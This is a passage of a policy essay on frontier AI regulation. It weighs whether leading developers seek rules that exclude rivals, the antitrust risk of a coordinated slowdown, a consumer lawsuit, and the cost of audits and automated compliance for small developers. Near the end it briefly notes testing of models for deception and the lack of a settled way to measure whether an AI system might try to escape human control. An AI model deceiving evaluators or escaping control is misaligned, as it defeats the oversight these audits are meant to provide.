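Other critics want strict regulation but don't trust the companies to design it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejects both Trump's view that no rules are needed and the idea of letting Anthropic and OpenAI write them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects that his company is winning the race he wants to slow. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf's newsletter on the same essay, notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. OpenAI did postpone its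 share sale, and Altman gave safety work as the reason.

### Who would bear the cost of the proposed rules

A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would seek rules that burdened it little. A requirement for embedded evaluators doesn't fit that description perfectly, because Anthropic accepted them before any law required them, and it has more unreleased research to expose than a developer behind the frontier. But a company of its size can pay for them far more easily than an entrant.

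The effect of a speed limit depends even more on which companies must obey it. Raschka measured a 93-day lead for closed models over open-weight ones. Suppose a law delays one new model by 90 days, everything else continues as before, and the follower doesn't depend on the leader for ideas.

| Who must wait 90 days | Leader's advantage afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the leader | 3 days |
| Both | 93 days |
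| Only the follower | 183 days |

A law that covered only the leading developers would erase almost all of their advantage over open-weight developers, whereas one that covered everyone would preserve their lead and make it easier to keep, since rivals could not catch up during any delay the law required. Amodei openly described the second outcome in his essay, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

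Because American law can't directly slow research in China, Amodei argues that democratic countries should slow down only as far as their lead allows. He also wants the United States to keep the export controls that limit Chinese developers' access to chips, their most important input. He gives national security as the reason, but if the controls work, they also weaken some of Anthropic's lowest-priced competitors.

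The threshold in the October draft can support either side of the argument. It is a tenth of the level in the state laws, so it would probably cover many models that those laws miss, including Anthropic's own. But it would also cover training runs that a well-funded start-up can afford. A lower threshold with a revenue test could cover Anthropic's models while exempting the start-up.

### How the companies treated small developers

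Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, according to Lawfare. In 2025, Anthropic also supported California's SB 53, which uses a revenue test to exempt start-ups from its most expensive duties. If Anthropic had wanted to use the law against start-ups, it would have had reason to oppose that test.

When OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, observers said it would favour established companies, according to R Street. Two days later, Altman posted that regulatory capture was bad and that regulators should leave models below a capability threshold alone.

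A company that supports exemptions for the smallest firms is less likely to be trying to burden them. But these exemptions don't protect the rivals that worry a leader most, such as Meta, xAI or a Chinese company whose models are a few months behind. An incumbent could sincerely support an exemption for 5,000 start-ups and still gain from a rule that holds back its five closest competitors. Support for exemptions is therefore better evidence against Sacks's version of the accusation, which is about start-ups, than against the version open-weight developers make.

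### Whether the view came before the market lead

Amodei began working on AI risk by 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that governments should regulate the development of superhuman AI. Both men were concerned about AI risk before they had a market position to protect.

Their specific requests have changed, however. Amodei now writes that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By the time he asked for one, Anthropic led the market. His explanation is plausible, because the Hugging Face attack and the use of AI to build AI were new in 2026. But the same events would also have made a slowdown more valuable to a market leader with more to lose.

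OpenAI has changed its position more sharply. After proposing licences in 2023, Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In 2026 the company again supported standards, along with a federal law to replace state rules. If OpenAI's main aim had been to control entry through licensing, it would have had little reason to argue against it in 2025. These changes fit a firm that adapts its requests to the political climate, which may be self-interested without being a plan to exclude rivals.

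Outsiders also proposed coordination before the leading companies took it up. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) described a scheme in which all developers would pause related work if one model failed a safety test. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), dated September 4, 2026, eight days before Amodei published his essay, called on frontier developers to negotiate a joint slowdown framework that outsiders could verify.

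### What large developers opposed and what their money funded

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which suggests that large developers do not generally want safety rules as a barrier to rivals. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Anthropic asked for changes, and later told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

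The three developers' opposition to the bill is strong evidence against the idea that the industry always seeks regulation. It is weaker evidence against a more careful version of Stigler's theory, in which companies resist rules that cost them a lot and promote milder ones that suit them. All three could have met the bill's requirements more easily than a new entrant, but the bill also exposed them to lawsuits and gave them little to gain, since few small rivals were close to its threshold.

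Campaign money has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, announced more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposed what it considered excessive state regulation, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

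The larger sum therefore went toward opposing the kind of rule that supposedly serves incumbents. Brockman donated personally, not on behalf of OpenAI, but his donation is hard to reconcile with a united campaign by the leading developers to regulate their rivals out of the market. Anthropic fits the accusation better than the others because it has paid to promote regulation.

Anthropic has also suffered politically. Amodei says its support for regulation has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, and that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. These are his own judgments. The California ruling in the Pentagon case supports part of his account, but the appeals court's ruling does not.

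It would have been commercially safer for Anthropic not to offend the government, which can withdraw contracts and restrict exports. But a reputation for principle helps the company recruit researchers and may attract some customers, so offending the government doesn't prove that it acted without self-interest.

Anthropic's record on Sacks's test is mixed. Since his challenge, it has delayed a training run, let in embedded evaluators and promised to wait briefly before using new models in research. It took these steps without waiting for a law, but it hasn't slowed as much as it wants a law to require. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the companies could slow down at any time, although competition and planned share sales discourage them. Under that pressure, a company might ask for a rule that binds everyone whether or not its concern for safety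 is sincere.

### Whether campaigners and companies want the same rules

Yandle's alliance is strongest when moral campaigners support the same law as the firms that profit from it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders, agreeing with Anthropic that Congress should make independent audits mandatory.

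The signers disagreed with the industry about who should be in charge. They asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards, and said developers could not be trusted to write them. They also wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws, which OpenAI's June proposal would prevent. On these questions, the campaigners are arguing against the companies rather than giving them moral cover.

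A standards body controlled by three incumbents can shape a market without any law. It might require a test that its members already run, or one that suits closed models better than open-weight ones. If courts or large customers then treated its standard as the normal level of care, a developer outside the body would have to comply or lose business. The members could sincerely believe in every test they adopted, since each would choose from methods it knew.

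### When safety cooperation restricts competition

American antitrust law is especially strict about agreements between competitors. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even if the companies don't discuss prices. The antitrust risk of cooperating on safety varies widely with the form the cooperation takes.

| Form of cooperation | How it could reduce harm | How it could restrict competition |
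|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | One developer blocks an attacker that another has already caught | Very little, unless talks extend to prices or release plans |
| Common safety standards | No developer wins customers by dropping the required safeguards | Members may choose standards that suit their own products |
| An agreed limit on progress | Safety research has time to catch up | Customers wait longer for better models, and leaders face less pressure |

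The Banks–Schiff bill concerns the first row. Amodei's plan needs the third as well, and he wrote that some safety conversations would require a narrow antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

An agreement can reduce harm and restrict output at the same time. In the simple Cournot market used earlier, where a − c is 100 and b is 1, two competing firms with no fixed costs sell 33.3 units each and earn 1,111 each. If they agree to sell only 25 units each, the price rises and each earns 1,250. Buyers valued each lost unit, on average, at 41.7 more than it would have cost to produce.

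Society gains from the agreement if each unit also causes more than 41.7 of harm to outsiders, and loses if the harm is less. The two firms each earn an extra 139 either way, because outsiders bear the harm, so one can't tell from their willingness to sign whether the agreement protects the public. A slowdown restricts improvement more than the number of answers sold, but the same conflict between the firms' interests and the public's can arise.

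### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026)). They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of a wider class of consumers. The alleged harm is to paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

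The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead anyway shows intent.

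The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Several executives can each conclude that AI should slow down, and say so in public, without promising one another anything. Lehane's statement is better evidence of cooperation, but work on a standards body is not necessarily a pact to delay models. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, perhaps by identifying improvements that were delayed.

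They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their case doesn't depend on it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an engineers' association could not defend its restraint on price competition by arguing that such competition would lead to unsafe structures. AI developers would face a similar difficulty if their main defence was that competition makes them careless.

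### What antitrust experts recommend

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked experts from across the political spectrum whether safety cooperation needs special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many of those thought guidance from regulators would help. A company could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned agreement. Officials could then examine a single standard or information exchange without giving the whole industry a permanent exemption.

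One expert warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that regulators could legally weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. That expert therefore preferred guidance to assuming that existing law already allows safety agreements. A third thought a standards organisation could work under current law. A fourth wanted the government to regulate frontier models directly, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep the models safe.

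The Chamber, a business lobby, published the answers without giving a count, so they show the range of views more reliably than how common each view was. The last answer goes furthest towards solving the problem, because if Congress sets a speed limit, companies don't have to agree on one among themselves. But it moves the risk of capture from the companies' meetings to the drafting of the law.

### Motive and effect

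Little evidence suggests that the leading developers invented or exaggerated AI risk to exclude rivals. Amodei and Altman had their main concerns before they had markets to defend, several large companies opposed safety bills, and the frontier laws that passed exempt small developers. There is much stronger evidence that companies favour rules that suit them. OpenAI went into the most detail about replacing state laws, and Anthropic wants rivals to accept a form of oversight it has already adopted.

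Legislators can study whether a rule would exclude rivals without knowing anyone's motives. They need to know which developers it covers, what each would pay and who decides whether a model passes. A rule can raise rivals' costs even if its author never considered them. A rule meant to hold rivals back can also fail, for example if it limits how fast the leading developer can advance while competitors abroad catch up.

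Even a sincere company is likely to propose rules that favour it, because it knows its own methods best. Suppose two rules would prevent the same amount of harm. One requires tests that a leader already runs, and costs the leader $1 million a year and an entrant $20 million. The other requires a new kind of safeguard, and costs the leader $50 million and the entrant $5 million. The leader's researchers have seen the tests work and can explain them to a legislator in detail, so they may recommend the tests in good faith. The entrant would have recommended the safeguard, but it has no lobbyist to make that case.

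## Ways to lower the cost for smaller developers

If AI systems could do most of the work that a safety rule requires, complying would cost a small developer little more than running those systems. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O’Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect this for many tasks and call it automated compliance. An AI system would test a new model, write up the results, watch for incidents and send reports to regulators. This would reduce the fixed cost of a safety duty, which burdens developers with few sales most.

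### What AI systems can take over

| Kind of duty | Work that AI systems could do | Cost that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Attack the model, run standard tests and score the answers | Human testers, where a rule requires them |
| Paperwork | Follow changes in the law, write reports and answer regulators | Staff time to check the work |
| Security | Look for weaknesses and block suspicious outputs | Guards and special hardware at the data centre |
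| Waiting periods | None | The whole delay |

A rule can impose a delay that software cannot shorten. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a rule that makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights. And if an automated test finds a danger, the developer still has to fix the model, which can cost more than the test.

Some of this automation already exists. Software does most of the monitoring of Anthropic's AI agents, and Deloitte markets automated compliance for the California and New York frontier laws. Neither example shows that compliance has become cheap for small developers, because Anthropic had a large budget to build its system and Deloitte's claims are advertising. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that only algorithms can keep up with AI rules, but that researchers have yet to specify how those algorithms should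 work.

A small developer may also have to buy automated compliance tools from a rival. If the best tools run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the developer will pay one of them for each test and may have to reveal details of an unreleased model. A good enough open-weight model would avoid both problems. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators should give approved tools special legal status only if several suppliers compete to sell them, since one or two suppliers could charge high prices.

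### Delaying a rule until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some laws include an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until AI can automate compliance for less than a set cost. This would limit the cost for every firm the rule covers, whereas a coverage threshold exempts the firms least able to pay but leaves the cost high for the rest.

Their example is a ban on exporting certain model weights without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million in compute to train and made an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen. Measuring this now takes a lot of work by human experts, which a large firm can afford more easily than a small one. The ban would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce decided that an automated test met these conditions:

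- It wrongly flags at most 1% of the models outside the ban.
- It misses at most 1% of the models the ban covers.
- It costs at most $10,000 per model and is available to all covered firms on fair terms.
- It produces a summary that people can easily check.

The figures are only illustrations, but certifying such a test would be hard. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to try it on about 300 of them without a miss. There may not be that many dangerous models. Officials could test altered versions of a few models instead, but the result might not hold for a new model. Developers that profit from delay would put pressure on the Secretary, and they could always argue that the test wasn't ready. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that someone could use the test's scores to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

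Waiting for compliance to become cheaper could also allow serious harm if dangerous models arrive first. Suppose 40 developers could each comply for $1 million this year or $100,000 next year. Waiting would save them $36 million in total. But if the rule would have cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster this year from 1% to 0.5%, waiting would also add $50 million of expected harm, most of it to other people. A legislature could limit this risk by setting a date on which the rule takes effect even if nobody has certified a test.

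### Public testing and free tools

A government institute can pay once to develop tests and then use them on many companies' models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. The institute and its smaller American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. In July 2025, Singapore, Japan, the UK and several other governments announced joint tests of AI agents. A draft federal bill would give the American centre $100 million a year to build standards and manage an audit programme, according to Airia, a software vendor.

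Small developers may get little of this help. Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers choose models partly by how risky they expect each one to be and how much they can learn from testing it. A start-up with an ordinary model ranks low on both. To help start-ups like this, an institute would have to reserve some of its capacity for small companies or give them tools to run the tests themselves.

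Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published in July. Such a body could spread the cost of tests across the industry, but a new developer might hesitate to hand an unreleased model to an organisation run by its largest competitors.

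Free software avoids that difficulty. The UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which also offers open testing tools, has operated for several years (Brown, 2026, *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*). Some large developers give away safeguard models, which check whether a request or answer is dangerous. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. A small company that uses one saves most of the cost of building its own filter.

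A small developer still has to pay to run the filter, which can cost it proportionally more than a large one. The computation needed to process text grows roughly in line with a model's number of parameters. If the first Llama Guard, which had 7 billion parameters, reads every request and answer once, it adds about 1% to the computation of a 700-billion-parameter model but about 100% to that of a 7-billion-parameter model. The real difference in cost is smaller, because processing existing text is more efficient than generating new text, but a maker of small models would still need a much smaller filter.

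The most sensitive tests can't be released for anyone to download. Brundage and colleagues warn that the questions and answers in a biosecurity test may contain dangerous information. Developers can also train their models on public tests, which can raise scores without making the models safer. So although a small developer can get free software for running tests, it may still need an institute to run the ones that matter most for catastrophic risk.

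### Standard forms and mutual recognition

Standard documents reduce legal and negotiating costs. Most outside testing takes place under confidential contracts that each developer and tester negotiate separately. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations founded in December 2025, recommends minimum terms called AEF-1. OpenAI has published excerpts from its own testing agreements, which a start-up could use as a template. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, includes a standard form for documenting a model. O'Keefe and Frazier note that developers can rely on such codes to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

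A template may lead companies to fill in every box and overlook risks it doesn't list. It may also fit some business models badly. Brundage and colleagues designed their audit proposals for closed models and say that only part of their advice applies to open-weight ones.

Mutual recognition saves more, because one government accepts an assessment made for another. Suppose an assessment costs $500,000, and adapting it for each additional jurisdiction costs $50,000. A developer that sells in four jurisdictions would pay $2 million for separate assessments, but $650,000 if all four governments accepted the same one. In 2019, the United States and the European Union completed such an arrangement for medicines that lets each rely on the other's factory inspections.

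The three state laws on frontier AI are similar enough that a company can reuse much of its compliance work, but it may still have to file separately in each state.

Mutual recognition of approvals fails if one jurisdiction has weak standards, since developers can get approved there and then sell everywhere. It is also hardest to arrange between rival countries. Brundage and colleagues point out that Chinese data laws and American export controls can prevent foreign auditors from inspecting AI systems.

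### Who can audit developers

Demand for outside audits is growing quickly. California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory (CalMatters, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026), and Virginia has ordered a study of whether independent auditing organisations would work (DLA Piper, 2026). A Massachusetts bill would require an annual audit of each covered developer's compliance and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months (Irwin, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, 2026).

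Few people can do this work. Kevin Frazier, co-author of the paper on automated compliance, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20, and METR had 21 to 50. Irwin reports that six METR staff were due to get access similar to an employee's under an arrangement announced in October. If METR hadn't grown since January, that arrangement would occupy 12% to 29% of its staff.

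Accounting and cybersecurity firms have many more auditors, but most lack the experience with frontier models that the Illinois law demands. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms could team up with specialised testers, and that graduate students and other academics could train as auditors. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are writing a bill under which the government would do some of the audits until enough private organisations are ready.

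The White House Accord leaves the choice of auditor more open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified or what independence means, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms could do them. Strict qualifications would improve audits but reduce the number of people allowed to do them, and Desai warns against making audits too expensive for smaller firms.

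### What an audit might cost

Auditors rarely publish their prices, but their budgets give a rough idea. AVERI, a non-profit that designs audit standards, wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year. At the same rate, five people working for three months would cost about $580,000. A developer that needed one such audit and three risk evaluations of the same size each year would pay about $2.3 million. This is less than 0.5% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but about 12% for one with $20 million. A commercial auditor would add a profit margin, and a shortage of auditors could raise the price further.

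Auditors will probably serve the largest developers first. These developers can pay more, their models interest researchers more, and six of them have promised the White House to hire auditors by December 31. The promise sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a small company can't use it to predict when they will be free again. In Illinois, a company that becomes a large frontier developer after the audit duty begins will have 90 days to hire an auditor, and its established rivals may already have booked the best ones.

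Most small companies don't legally need a frontier audit, but their customers may ask for proof of safety. The American accountants' association and the AI Underwriting Company now offer a combined examination of a company's security controls and its AI agents. They repeat the technical tests every quarter, which keeps the results current but gives the company a recurring bill. A start-up that builds on someone else's model can save money if the model's developer has already been audited. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of the start-up would not be fully credible without an audit of the developer.

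An industry-wide levy would turn the fixed cost of audits into one that rises with a developer's sales. Brundage and colleagues list such a levy among several ways of paying auditors that might make them more independent. If every developer paid 0.1% of its revenue into a common fund, Anthropic would contribute about $33 million a year at its average revenue rate for the first half of 2026, which is two and a half times AVERI's two-year budget. A developer with $20 million in revenue would pay $20,000. Large developers would object to paying for their rivals' audits.

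Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A small developer's customers may therefore learn very little from even an expensive audit of that risk.

### When a small developer's model is dangerous

Lawmakers can also increase duties in steps as developers get closer to the frontier. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. Companies at the frontier would start at the first, which matches the most thorough audits done today. Those closest to the lead would soon move to the second, in which auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. Auditors can't yet provide the top two levels, and only the highest would rule out serious deception by the company. A developer behind the leaders would therefore pay for less work, but Brundage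 and colleagues warn that start-ups unable to afford even a basic audit might not launch their products.

Steps based on revenue or headcount have a more basic problem, since a small company's model can do as much harm as a large company's. If the cost of training a model with a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a $250 million training run would cost about $9 million three years later, which a company with $20 million in revenue might be able to afford. Some narrow models could be dangerous even sooner. A model trained mainly on biological data may score poorly on general tests but still help someone design a pathogen.

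A rule can meet this objection by basing duties on what a model can do. Every potentially dangerous model would get a cheap test, and only developers whose models failed would owe the full set of duties. The table compares this with two simpler rules. It assumes 200 developers with one model each. Five of the models are dangerous, and three of those five belong to the ten large developers. The full set of duties costs $3 million, and the test's price and error rates come from O'Keefe and Frazier's example.

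| Who owes the full duties | Total cost | Dangerous models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer | $600 million | 5 of 5 |
| Large developers only | $30 million | 3 of 5 |
| Developers whose models fail the cheap test | $23 million | Almost always 5 of 5 |

The third rule costs the least and misses the fewest dangerous models for the money, but it depends on a test that may not exist yet. If the test wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models instead of 1%, the total cost would rise to about $75 million. Developers also might not know whether the rule covered them until they had trained the model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that computing power and revenue are easier for regulators to use. A law could use training cost to decide which developers must take the cheap test, and the result to decide which of them have further obligations.

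The definition of capability matters too. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. That would include the leading open-weight models, which Raschka found were three to six months behind. But a model that could help someone build a weapon would drop out of the category once it was more than a year behind, even though it would be just as dangerous. A fixed threshold for dangerous abilities would still cover it.

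Capability-based duties can still exclude small developers. A start-up with $20 million in revenue whose model failed the test would owe 15% of its revenue. A public fund could pay for some of its tests and safeguards, because they protect people who aren't its customers. This is safer than subsidising its compute, which can make a race more dangerous, but the difference is smaller than it looks because the company can spend the money it saves on training a more capable model.
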